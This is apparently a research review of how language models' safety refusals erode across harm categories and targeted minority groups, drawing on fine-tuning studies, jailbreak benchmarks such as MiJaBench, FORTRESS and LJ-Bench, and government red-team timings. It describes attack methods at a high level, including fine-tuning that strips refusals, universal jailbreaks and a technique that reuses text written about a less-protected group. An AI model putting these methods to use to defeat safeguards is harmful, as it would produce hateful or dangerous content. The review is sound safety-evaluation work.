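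Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that helps to separate these ideas, reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two sets of everyday questions, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Both versions gave the model practice at answering, but it had little to learn from its own answers because it was already likely to produce them. Training on its own answers damaged refusals much less, and with one of the two question sets the model even became safer after the first pass through the data. This favours forgetting as the explanation, since practice at answering did little harm unless the answers were new.

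### Four fragile categories in 2023

Qi and colleagues took 11 types of harm from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta and gathered 30 harmful requests for each type. They then fine-tuned one model from each company with a single pass through ordinary data. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. GPT-4 rated every answer to the harmful requests from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table shows the share of answers rated 5.

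| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Qi and colleagues found that refusals were weaker for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories in all five cases. Both models they tested are long out of date, but this was early evidence that models lose their refusals faster for some types of harm than for others. They chart the score for each category but don't print the values.

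Llama 2 fully complied with at most two of the 330 requests before fine-tuning, so different starting points can't explain its pattern. But the numbers are small. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it fully complied with 53 requests, an average of about five per category. Chance is unlikely to have put the same four categories among the weakest in all five cases, but all five used the same 30 requests per category. If the malware requests happened to be unusually mild, malware would look fragile every time.

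Qi and colleagues suggested that the pattern may have arisen because the developers' safety data covered some types of harm less than others, or because the pretraining text was uneven. They could not tell which, because neither company had published its data. They expected extra alignment training on the weak categories to make the models more robust, but they did not test this.

Qi and colleagues found that Meta's usage policy had no counterpart to OpenAI's rules on economic harm and political campaigning, a small clue that Meta may have trained Llama 2 less on those categories. But both policies forbade malware and fraud, and OpenAI's covered all four categories. The policies were also a poor guide to training. Qi and colleagues left out OpenAI's rules on tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions because OpenAI's models mostly complied with such requests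 before any fine-tuning.

Which refusals are lost may also depend on how closely the harmful requests resemble ordinary work. A request for malicious code, a misleading advertisement or a campaign letter can look much like an ordinary office task and differ mainly in its purpose. Qi and colleagues note that automatic filters, which mostly look for toxic or explicit language, often miss malware, deception and political campaigning. Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks might therefore weaken these refusals first, however many safety examples the developers had used.

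Fine-tuning both models on small sets of harmful examples did far more damage, removing refusals across nearly all types of harm. Like extreme rounding, this perturbation is so strong that no category can hold up much better than another.

### Category shifts in 213 later models

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested 213 models that other people had fine-tuned and shared publicly on Hugging Face. Earlier evidence on categories came from a few models that researchers had fine-tuned themselves. Of the 213 models, 121 derive from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 92 from Google's Gemma3-12B-it. They gave 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to each model and to the original it came from. Another language model rated the answers on the same scale from 1 to 5, and the shift for a category is the change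 in its average rating.

After further fine-tuning, responses in many harm categories shifted towards compliance on average. For Qwen, the shifts were relatively large in disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. Copyright shifted towards refusal in both Qwen and Gemma. The size of a category's shift, and sometimes its direction, differed between the two model families.

In many categories, the standard deviation across fine-tuned models was larger than the average shift, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen to any one model. The average can still reflect more than chance. If a category's average shift were half its standard deviation, the average across 121 independent models would be more than five standard errors from zero. But if the shifts were normally distributed, about three in ten of those models would still have become safer in that category.

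The models aren't fully independent either. One uploader supplied 17 of the 121 Qwen models, and 11 of those appear from their names to be snapshots of a single training run. Another uploader supplied 15. Some names also suggest that the fine-tuning was meant to strengthen refusals. Part of the spread must come from these different aims rather than from how easily each category loses its refusals.

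Many of the shifts were also tiny. Yoshida and colleagues label a shift of less than 0.08 "largely unchanged", and this was apparently the most common label. Their baseline, which always predicts the most common label, was right 65% of the time for 12 Qwen models and 54% of the time for nine Gemma models across nine categories. Categories with few requests can easily cross the 0.08 threshold. There are 327 requests about violence but only 20 about politics, so if the rating of one answer about politics changes from 1 to 3, that category's average shifts by 0.1.

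The copyright result may reflect lost memory rather than stronger restraint. A model can reproduce a protected text only if it remembers it, so fine-tuning that damaged its memory would make it look safer. The judging model's ratings for this category are also harder to interpret because the policy it had to apply doesn't list copyright infringement.

Cyberattacks and fraud were weak points in both studies, which were three years apart and tested models from different developers. (Disinformation was too, in a sense, because Qi and colleagues counted it as fraud.) The studies share some requests, since Yoshida and colleagues included the earlier benchmark among their four sources. Still, the repeated result makes it less likely that something peculiar to one company's safety data caused the weakness. Developers may all cover these harms thinly, or refusals of them may be easy to erode however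 much training they get. Yoshida and colleagues did not examine alignment data, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

### How far the loss depends on the test and the new data

A ranking of categories from one fine-tuned model may change if the fine-tuning is repeated. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tested the 150 saved versions on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across five runs. The benchmark has ten requests for each of 44 types of harm, so one changed answer moves a category's rate by ten percentage points, which could easily reorder the categories.

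Models that lose their refusals also don't always give equally harmful answers. Fraser and colleagues scored answers to requests for hate speech and found that fine-tuning on Dolly made Mistral-7B's answers more toxic on average. It had much less effect on the toxicity of Llama's answers, although Llama was fulfilling more unsafe requests overall. In one example, Llama complied but wrote something essentially harmless.

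The kind of harmless data used for fine-tuning seems to matter a lot. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five chat models on five narrow tasks, such as turning questions into database queries or summarising conversations, then asked them 700 harmful questions covering 14 types of harm. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave no harmful answers before fine-tuning, none after four of the tasks and 0.9% after the other. The same model fully complied with 16.1% of Qi and colleagues' requests after training on Alpaca. Mistral 7B was less stable, with a harmful answer rate that started at 11.7% and ended between 9.6% and 21.3%, depending on the task.

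Some of the contrast for Llama 2 may come from differences in method. Yang and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, whereas Qi and colleagues updated the whole model, and the two studies used different harmful requests. But training on general instructions plausibly weakens refusals more than training on database queries, because general instructions cover more of the situations in which a model must either answer or refuse.

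### Same amount of safety data, different losses

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports an experiment that varied the alignment data while keeping its size fixed. The researchers started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B to control all its later training. They used 52,000 general examples to teach it to converse, and mixed in safety examples made from harmful prompts and the answers Meta's chat version of the model gave.

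They measured how similar each of these safety examples was to the later fine-tuning data by comparing the model's internal state at the last token of the example's answer with the states that data produced. They trained one version of the model on the most similar safety examples, another on the least similar, and a third on a random selection. Each set had 1,000 or 5,000 examples. The later fine-tuning data included Alpaca, conversation summaries and small sets chosen to break refusals.

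After fine-tuning, models whose safety examples were most similar to the fine-tuning data gave harmful answers up to 10.33 percentage points more often than models whose examples were least similar. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* attributes this to overfitting, in which safety behaviour learned from a narrow range of examples breaks down when new training concentrates on the same range.

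The compared sets were the same size, so the amount of safety data cannot explain the gap. Two types of harm with the same number of training examples could therefore differ in robustness because one is closer to what the model learns next. If safety examples about malware resemble ordinary programming tasks, fine-tuning on programming tasks might weaken those refusals more than refusals about violence. The experiment did not test this. Choosing examples by similarity probably also changed the mix of harms in each set, which could explain part of the gap.

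### The data-volume theory

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes more generally that, under further fine-tuning, a model keeps what it learned from large datasets and loses what it learned from small ones. The paper calls this elasticity.

The theory treats a language model as a way to compress text. A good code uses fewer bits for likelier tokens, about −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so a dataset takes fewer bits to store when the model predicts it better. The compression rate γ(Dᵢ) is the compressed length of dataset Dᵢ divided by its original length, so training that lowers the loss on a dataset also lowers its compression rate.

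To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues define a normalised compression rate:

γ(Dᵢ/D) = log M − γ(Dᵢ)

D is all the datasets together. M is the number of end points in a branching tree of the possible answers in Dᵢ, cut off at the depth that the model can capture. The paper treats a smaller normalised rate as better compression. The formula as printed implies the opposite, because a smaller γ(Dᵢ) gives a larger result, but the theorem makes sense only if a smaller rate means better compression.

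The theorem concerns a large dataset D₁, a smaller one D₂ and the new fine-tuning data D₃. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| be how many times larger the first is than the second, and let l = |D₃|/|D₂| be the relative size of the new data. If k is much larger than 1 and l is much smaller than 1, then

dγ(D₂/D)/dl = Θ(k × dγ(D₁/D)/dl)

and both derivatives are positive. The symbol Θ means that the two sides are of the same order, up to constant factors. As the new data grow, the model gets worse at compressing both older datasets, but it gets worse at the smaller one roughly k times as fast. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment, the effects of alignment would wear away about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end: the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

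The proof assumes that the datasets don't overlap, that their distributions are distinct and independent, and that each follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the theory's main limitation. The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and uses only the new data, which should make forgetting easier.

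Their first experiment tested whether a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves on to a later one. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, one of them about safety, and saved three snapshots during each run. They then trained later snapshots on answers from earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on answers from later ones. The loss was lower when later snapshots learned from earlier ones in all 27 comparisons, though on the safety data the gap was sometimes below 0.001. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier snapshots' answers were simpler and so easier for any model to predict.

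### From whole datasets to single categories

Ji and colleagues let D₁ and D₂ stand for pretraining and alignment, or for a main and a secondary aim of alignment. D₁ could also be the safety examples about one type of harm and D₂ those about another. The theorem would then imply that the better-covered type loses less of its refusal behaviour, as the claim about emphasis predicts. Ji and colleagues neither prove nor test this inference, and several of the theorem's conditions fail when the datasets are harm categories.

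The theorem applies only when D₁ is far larger than D₂. In Olmo 3's and Gretel's safety data, the most covered category has only about 1.3 to 1.7 times as many examples as the least covered. The unspecified constants in Θ could easily outweigh a ratio that small.

The new data must also be much smaller than D₂, so l should be far below 1. But about 5,000 of Olmo 3's safety examples mention disability, and Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, which makes l about 10.

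Harm categories are hardly independent. Refusals about fraud and malware use similar words and may rely on the same internal directions, so examples about one could support refusals about the other. Compression covers every token of an answer, but the margin at the first few tokens may decide whether the model refuses. A model could therefore get much worse at predicting the exact wording of its old refusals and still refuse.

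Ji and colleagues' other main experiment varied the amount of safety training, and its result goes against the claim that heavily trained safety behaviours survive better. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned each version on smaller or similar amounts of unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer, but their scores fell faster before levelling off, and ended up lower. Models trained to write positive film reviews, and then negative ones, behaved the same way. In further tests, the early fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

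Ji and colleagues explain that more safety training takes a model further from its pretrained state, so it reverts faster. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem compares two datasets within one model, while the experiment compares models with different amounts of safety training. By analogy with the theorem, a heavily trained harm category should lose fewer refusals than a lightly trained one, but by analogy with the experiment, it should lose more and might even end up less safe. The experiment is closer to practice because it measured how safe the answers were and followed the usual training order. However, it used unsafe examples that directly opposed the earlier training, and harmless data might not produce the same reversal.

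Adding safety examples during fine-tuning helped in Qi and colleagues' tests, but using more than 250 made little further difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of full compliance was 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca alone, 21.8% with 250 safety examples mixed in, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The examples covered safety in general and were not aimed at malware, fraud or the other weak categories.

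## Which target groups stay protected under adversarial prompts

The most detailed comparison of target groups is MiJaBench, a benchmark of adversarial prompts that Brito and colleagues built from hate speech against 16 minorities and ran on 14 models. Black people were among the best protected groups and disabled people among the worst, as one would expect if developers trained most on the groups that Americans discuss most. But Brito and colleagues didn't have the models' training data, so this explanation uses public prominence as a proxy for training emphasis. They also measured protection only under attack, so their results don't show how much protection each group lost.

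### How MiJaBench holds the attack constant

Each prompt combines a hateful statement about a group, a fictional setting and one of four attack strategies. Brito and colleagues used a large language model, Qwen-3-235B, to merge the three into a single request. They told it to treat the prejudice as an established fact, because early drafts had asked open questions that a model could answer with a polite correction. They drew 2,000 statements for each group in each language and applied the strategies evenly, so that no group faced a harsher mix of attacks than another. The final set has 43,961 prompts, with 25,981 in English covering 13 groups and 17,980 in Portuguese covering nine.

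However, the statements come from two collections of hate speech with separate material on each minority, so those about one group may be more openly hateful than those about another. Brito and colleagues illustrate their finding with two prompts that share a strategy and a type of setting. Llama 3.3 70B refused the one about Mexicans and complied with the one about Chinese people. But in the first, the user asks for a policy that restricts where people of Mexican descent may settle, partly on genetic grounds, while in the second, the user asks for a rule that makes Chinese runners carry extra weight in a symbolic race. The difference in severity alone might explain the model's two answers.

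Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. To check the judges, three people labelled 2,112 answers, made up of one apparent refusal and one apparent success for each combination of language, group, strategy and model. The vote matched the human labels on 91.3% of the English answers and 89.6% of the Portuguese ones.

The sample size implies that the check covered 12 models (13 groups × 4 strategies × 12 models × 2 = 1,248 English answers), so it seems to have left out the two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which show some of the widest gaps. If an error rate of about one in ten were the same for every group, it would only shrink the gaps, but the published agreement figures aren't broken down by group.

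### Gaps of up to 42 points

The table gives English results for nine of the 13 groups. The other four (Latino, Asian, Middle Eastern and Native American people) averaged within about two points of the mean.

| Target group | Average distance from a model's mean, 14 models (points) | Defense rate, GPT-4o mini | Defense rate, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Defense rate, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 groups | 0 | 28% | 58% | 47% |
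| Black people | +12 | 54% | 75% | 67% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +7 | 36% | 63% | 64% |
| Muslims | +5 | 34% | 61% | 50% |
| Mexicans | +2 | 27% | 64% | 52% |
| Jewish people | +1 | 41% | 65% | 39% |
| Women | −3 | 23% | 54% | 49% |
| Chinese people | −6 | 20% | 51% | 33% |
| People with mental disabilities | −8 | 12% | 39% | 37% |
| People with physical disabilities | −8 | 16% | 38% | 40% |

The widest gap in defense rates was 42 points, between Black people and people with mental disabilities in GPT-4o mini. In every model except the smallest Qwen, which refused almost nothing, Black people were better protected than average and people with physical disabilities were less protected. Attack strategy mattered even more than target group, with average defense rates ranging from 7% to 39% across the four strategies and from about 17% to 37% across groups.

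Brito and colleagues conclude that models memorise which targets to refuse, because the models protected Mexicans more than Chinese people. Both groups are common targets of xenophobia, so a model that had learned to reject xenophobia should protect both. The gap in refusal rates is 19 points in Llama 3.3 70B but only eight on average, and it disappears in two of the Qwen models, which refused about one prompt in twenty. Even Mexicans were only slightly better protected than average, by two points. The conclusion about memorising is also hard to reconcile with a training experiment in the same study, in which refusals carried over to a group that the researchers had left out of the data.

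Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. When Brito and colleagues resampled the prompts, the typical uncertainty was about two points either way. This makes about 31% of the English results indistinguishable from the model's own average, but the uncertainty is far too small to explain the results for Black or disabled people.

### The awkward case of women

Women were less protected under attack than emphasis would predict. Gender is either the most covered attribute in Olmo 3's safety data or closer to race than to disability, depending on how the examples are counted. Yet under attack, women were nearly 16 points below Black people and only about five above disabled people. They fell below the average in 11 of the 14 models and were clearly above it only in the two largest Llama models. This does not refute the claim about emphasis, because Olmo 3 was not among the models tested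 and an example that mentions gender need not be about hostility towards women. But it does mean that prominence in public debate and a high count of training examples are not enough to predict which groups a model protects.

A possible explanation is that models are slower to recognise hatred of women as hatred of a group. Wang and Song (2026) tested this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* by inserting the names of seven groups in turn into 325 hateful sentence templates, so that only the target changed. They asked four language models, all in use in September 2026, whether each sentence was hateful and why.

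Two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. A third had a gap of 1.6 points, and the fourth missed almost nothing. The model with the largest gap missed 30 templates when they were about women. For 22 of those, it described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but cited protected status when the same words were about another group. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

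If the chat models in MiJaBench share this blind spot, they would comply more readily with requests to demean women, however much they were trained to refuse them. The result cannot explain the low rates for disabled people, because Wang and Song found no significant gap for that group. They also tested short sentences rather than long disguised requests, and the blind spot could itself come from limited alignment training on misogyny.

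The same finding shows that a judge can have a good overall score and still make errors that affect one group, since all four classifiers were more than 95% accurate overall. Such errors would not explain why women appear poorly protected in MiJaBench, because a judge that overlooks misogyny would mark hateful answers as safe and make women look better protected than they are. Brito and colleagues also told their judges to treat every request as malicious, which probably reduces such errors.

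### Do larger models have wider gaps?

Brito and colleagues argue that increasing a model's size widens the gaps between groups, because the extra protection goes mostly to prominent ones. Their clearest example is Qwen-3, whose average defense rate rises from 2% with 1.7 billion parameters to 16% with 32 billion, while the standard deviation across groups rises from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points.

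Part of this increase in spread is a floor effect, because when a model's average is 2%, no group can be more than two points below it. Dividing the standard deviation by the average allows for this, and the ratio rises from 0.2 to about 0.39. If the spread had grown only in proportion to the average, it would have reached 3.2 points, so the floor accounts for roughly half of the final spread.

Even the starting ratio is doubtful. With 2,000 prompts per group and a true defense rate of 2% in every group, chance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The smallest Qwen model therefore shows almost no measurable difference between groups, and nearly any model that refuses more often would look less equal by comparison.

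The next table shows the same calculation for all 12 open models. Most of the spreads come from published deviations rounded to whole points, so the figures for the weakest models are rough. The last column compares the results for Black people and people with physical disabilities in log-odds, which are less affected by a low average.

| Model | Average defense rate | Standard deviation across groups (points) | Ratio of the two | Gap in log-odds |
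|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 2% | 0.4 | 0.20 | unclear |
| Qwen-3 4B | 5% | 2.0 | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 4% | 1.7 | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 16% | 6.2 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14% | 6.0 | 0.43 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 8.7 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 9.4 | 0.39 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 5.9 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 8.4 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
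| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 8.8 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 10.3 | 0.22 | 1.1 |

From about 4 billion parameters upwards, the ratio hardly changes with model size in any family, and the log-odds gap grows only a little. The spread in percentage points keeps growing, which matters to the people targeted, and nothing suggests that larger models treat groups more equally. But the claim that scale magnifies the inequality depends mainly on the smallest model in each family.

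Llama 3.2 1B is also evidence against any simple link with size. It has a higher average defense rate than Qwen-3 32B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o mini, so its small relative spread cannot be a floor effect. Brito and colleagues present it as proof that large gaps are avoidable. Other studies also suggest that the developer matters. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that refusal behaviour varies less within model families than between them. Cantini, Orsino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models*, found some small models safer than larger ones. Similar alignment data could explain a constant ratio within a family, but the models probably share much of their pretraining text too.

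### The same groups in Portuguese

Seven groups appear in both languages, counting the two English disability groups as one. They rank in a similar order (rank correlation 0.86), with Black people first and disabled people last in both languages. Jewish people move from fourth to second, and women move from just below the average (−3.4 points) to just above it (+0.5).

The gap between the most and least protected groups falls from about 20 points in English to nine in Portuguese. The average defense rate is nearly the same in both languages (25% in English and 24% in Portuguese), so a floor effect doesn't explain the drop. Less accurate judging in Portuguese can't explain much of it either. If the judges' errors affected safe and harmful answers equally, they would shrink the gaps by about 21% in Portuguese, only slightly more than the 17% in English.

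Brito and colleagues suggest that safety training is mostly in English, so its imbalances between groups weaken in other languages. If so, the extra protection some groups get from heavier training weakens when the prompt is perturbed by changing its language. The average defense rate for Black people, the best protected group, fell from about 37% in English to 29% in Portuguese, while the rate for disabled people, the worst protected group, rose from 17% to 20%.

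That comparison is rough, because the Portuguese prompts start from different hateful statements, which may be milder about some groups and harsher about others. The averages also combine large differences in opposite directions between models. Llama 3.3 70B defended against 47% of the English prompts and 74% of the Portuguese ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate fell from 58% to 34%.

The Portuguese prompts include older people, whom the English ones omit. This group had the lowest average of all, seven points below the mean, and in Llama 3.3 70B it was 20 points below. Cantini and colleagues, who used a smaller set of prompts built from fixed templates, also found age and disability among the biases that models resisted least.

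### What the models do without an attack

The MiJaBench study, including its appendices, has no results for the same requests without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, has such a baseline for types of harm. The types differed more before the attacks than under them, so one cannot assume that every target group starts from the same rate.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* comes closest to a baseline. It used no jailbreaks, and its hostile prompts come from ToxiGen, which also supplied MiJaBench's English statements, so it covers the same 13 groups. Nearly all the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of these prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, which is in both studies, gave harmful answers to 0.15% of the prompts about Black people and 0.07% of those about people with physical disabilities. Under attack in MiJaBench, its defense rates for the two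 groups were 56% and 32%. If the first pair of figures were the right baseline, the defense rates for both groups would have started close to 100%, and the rate for people with physical disabilities would have fallen much further.

But the two tests measure different behaviours. Many ToxiGen prompts are hateful remarks, and the audit counts a response as safe if the model disagrees. MiJaBench prompts are requests for new hateful text, so disagreeing is not an option. A model could respond equally well to remarks about every group and still be more likely to write abuse about some of them, with or without a jailbreak.

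The audit concludes that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups, but its own breakdown gives this little support. The conclusion best fits the Indian model Airavata-7B, which gave harmful answers to 8.99% of hostile prompts about mental disability and 3.00% of those about Black people. Of the 22 models listed, 13 gave harmful answers less often for physical disability than for Black people, and 15 did so less often for mental disability. The difference between judges is also larger than most of these gaps. One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's overall rate of harmful answers at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Attacks may therefore bring out the weak protection of disabled people seen in MiJaBench, or it may appear only when a user asks for new hateful text.

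Khorramrouz and Levy asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for hateful text, using identical wording for every group. They tested Gemini with its safety filter on and off. On average, the models refused requests about men and women least often and requests about transgender people most often. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the most refusals in every model, and Jews and Muslims were the religious groups with the most refusals.

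The low refusal rate for prompts targeting women in this test suggests that their weak protection in MiJaBench is at least partly due to a low refusal rate before the attacks. The attacks may have reduced refusals for women no more than for other groups. We can't tell whether this also holds for disabled people, because Khorramrouz and Levy did not include them.

GPT-4o's responses did not differ significantly between men, women, transgender and non-binary people (p = 0.087 in the paper's text, 0.209 in a table). The differences were highly significant in the other models, which received the same requests. If requests about women were simply milder, GPT-4o should have treated them more leniently too, so the way each developer trained its model probably plays a part. Chinese people were among GPT-4o's most refused targets, but in MiJaBench's attacks on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the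 same developer, they were eight points below average. Either the attacks removed an initial advantage, or the two models differ, or MiJaBench's statements about Chinese people are harder to recognise as hateful.

MiJaBench also lacks harmless prompts about each group, as Brito and colleagues acknowledge. A model that refused every prompt mentioning Black people would therefore get a perfect defense rate for them without detecting any hatred. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama 3.1 8B did refuse 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. Such over-refusal doesn't necessarily help under attack, since the same model's defense rate for Jewish people in MiJaBench was four points below its average.

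An attack can also exploit the fact that a model protects some groups less than others. Khorramrouz and Levy took requests that Llama 3.1 70B had refused for one group and fulfilled for another, and used the text it had written about the second group to obtain a version about the first. Two annotators judged 500 of these attempts and counted 94% and 85% as successful. They disagreed mainly about cases where the new text was milder than the original. By design, the test excluded requests that the model refused for every group, which may be the ones it refuses most firmly. For the remaining requests, the groups that the model protected more when asked plainly gained very little from that protection when an attacker could start with a less protected group.

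## Which types of harm stay refused under adversarial prompts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests in which experts needed five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only ten minutes to break those against another type of harmful request. These results seem to fit the claim that heavily trained safety behaviours survive better, since developers have worked especially hard on biological misuse. But public benchmarks show much smaller gaps between types of harm, and in one of them biology is among the worst protected. Developers' work on biological misuse also includes filters, which are separate from alignment training. Neither the report nor the benchmarks include counts of training examples for each type of harm.

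### How long experts need

The institute is a government body that tests leading models, often in partnership with their developers. Its experts look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different harmful requests to the same model. They record how long it takes to find one that extracts answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They found one for every system they tested, but the time it took differed between systems.

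| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Developer, biological requests | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |
| Release date, six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes (earlier) | over 7 hours (later) |

Expert time differed thirtyfold between types of request, but also tenfold between developers for the same type. The times are for individual models that the institute doesn't name, and an expert who already knows a working attack can finish in minutes, as happened with the earlier model in the last row. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's simulated attacks, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The thirtyfold gap is probably too large to be luck, but the exact ratio means little.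 Protection can also be uneven within one type of misuse, where the institute found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Biology is no longer the only area where jailbreaks take a long time to develop. In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives about the same figure. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

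Not every developer protects the most dangerous subjects well. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured what it would cost to make four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but that defeating those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Cost may become a better measure of safeguard strength than expert time, because attackers can now automate much of the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

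### Why FORTRESS finds such small gaps

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models with 500 adversarial prompts about threats to national security and public safety. Each prompt's writers also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain, and three language models answered these questions about each response. The risk score is the average percentage of questions that get a majority "yes", so a lower score is safer.

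| Model | Political violence and terrorism | Criminal and financial activity | Chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.3 | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7 | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 77.2 |

The three domains' scores are within five points of each other in every model, while the models differ by up to 55 points. Weapons of mass destruction and explosives have the highest risk score in four of the five models, the opposite of what the institute's times would suggest. Biology was also hard for most of the 26 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 70.2 on it, higher than its overall score. o3 had the most striking result in the other direction, scoring 3.6 for illegal weapons compared with 17.2 overall, but that category has only nine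 prompts.

The way the testers developed the prompts probably explains much of the conflict with the institute's results. They kept revising their prompts until one got past a model's safeguards. If a working prompt takes five hours to find for biology and ten minutes for fraud, each still adds one prompt to the benchmark, so the scores don't reflect the difference in effort. They measure how often prompts that work on one model also work on others. Knight and colleagues did not use the five models in the table to develop the prompts, which makes the comparison between these models fairer, but the scores still don't account for effort.

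They also include no results for the same harmful requests without an attack, so the risk scores measure how much protection remains under attack, but not how much was lost. Each prompt has its own questions, so a domain can look riskier just because its questions are easier to satisfy.

### Crimes against people, property and society

Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) include a baseline in *LJ-Bench*, though the models they tested are now old. They wrote 630 questions about 76 types of crime, taken mainly from Californian law, and put them to the models both plainly and under up to nine attacks. A language model scored each answer from 1 (useless to a criminal) to 5 (highly detailed and harmful).

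The paper's main conclusion about types of harm is that models are more susceptible to attacks aimed at society than to those aimed at individuals. The scores, averaged over the nine attacks, give this little support outside Gemini 1.0 Pro, where crimes against society, such as treason or arms trafficking, score about 0.3 higher than crimes against people. In Gemini 1.5 Pro and the five OpenAI models, the two categories are within about 0.1 of each other, and in two of these models crimes against people score slightly higher. These differences are small compared with the variation between single answers, whose scores often have a standard deviation of about 1.5.

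The table gives average scores on plain questions, then under attack, for four models that already answered many plain questions. The Gemini and GPT figures cover nine attacks, and the others cover five.

| Model | Against people | Against property | Against society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, looser filter | 1.5 → 3.1 (+1.6) | 2.2 → 3.7 (+1.5) | 1.5 → 3.4 (+1.9) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0 → 3.9 (+1.9) | 2.4 → 3.8 (+1.4) | 1.9 → 3.8 (+1.9) |
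| Mistral 7B | 2.0 → 3.8 (+1.8) | 2.4 → 3.9 (+1.5) | 1.9 → 3.7 (+1.8) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.2 → 3.6 (+1.4) | 2.7 → 3.8 (+1.1) | 2.2 → 3.7 (+1.5) |

Crimes against property, which include hacking, money laundering and arson, drew the most harmful answers to plain questions in all four models, but their scores rose least under attack. Much of the weakness in Gemini's refusals about property existed before the attack, although its scores under attack alone would make those refusals look the most fragile.

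The small rise doesn't show that those refusals are robust either, because a score that starts higher has less room to rise before it reaches 5. Mistral's scores rose by 59 to 61% of the available room in all three categories. Gemini's rose least for crimes against people (46%, compared with 54% for the other two), while GPT-3.5's rose most for crimes against people (63%) and least for property (55%), so no category was consistently the most affected. Under the strongest attack, all three categories scored at least 4.1 in every Gemini and OpenAI model, which left little refusal to compare.

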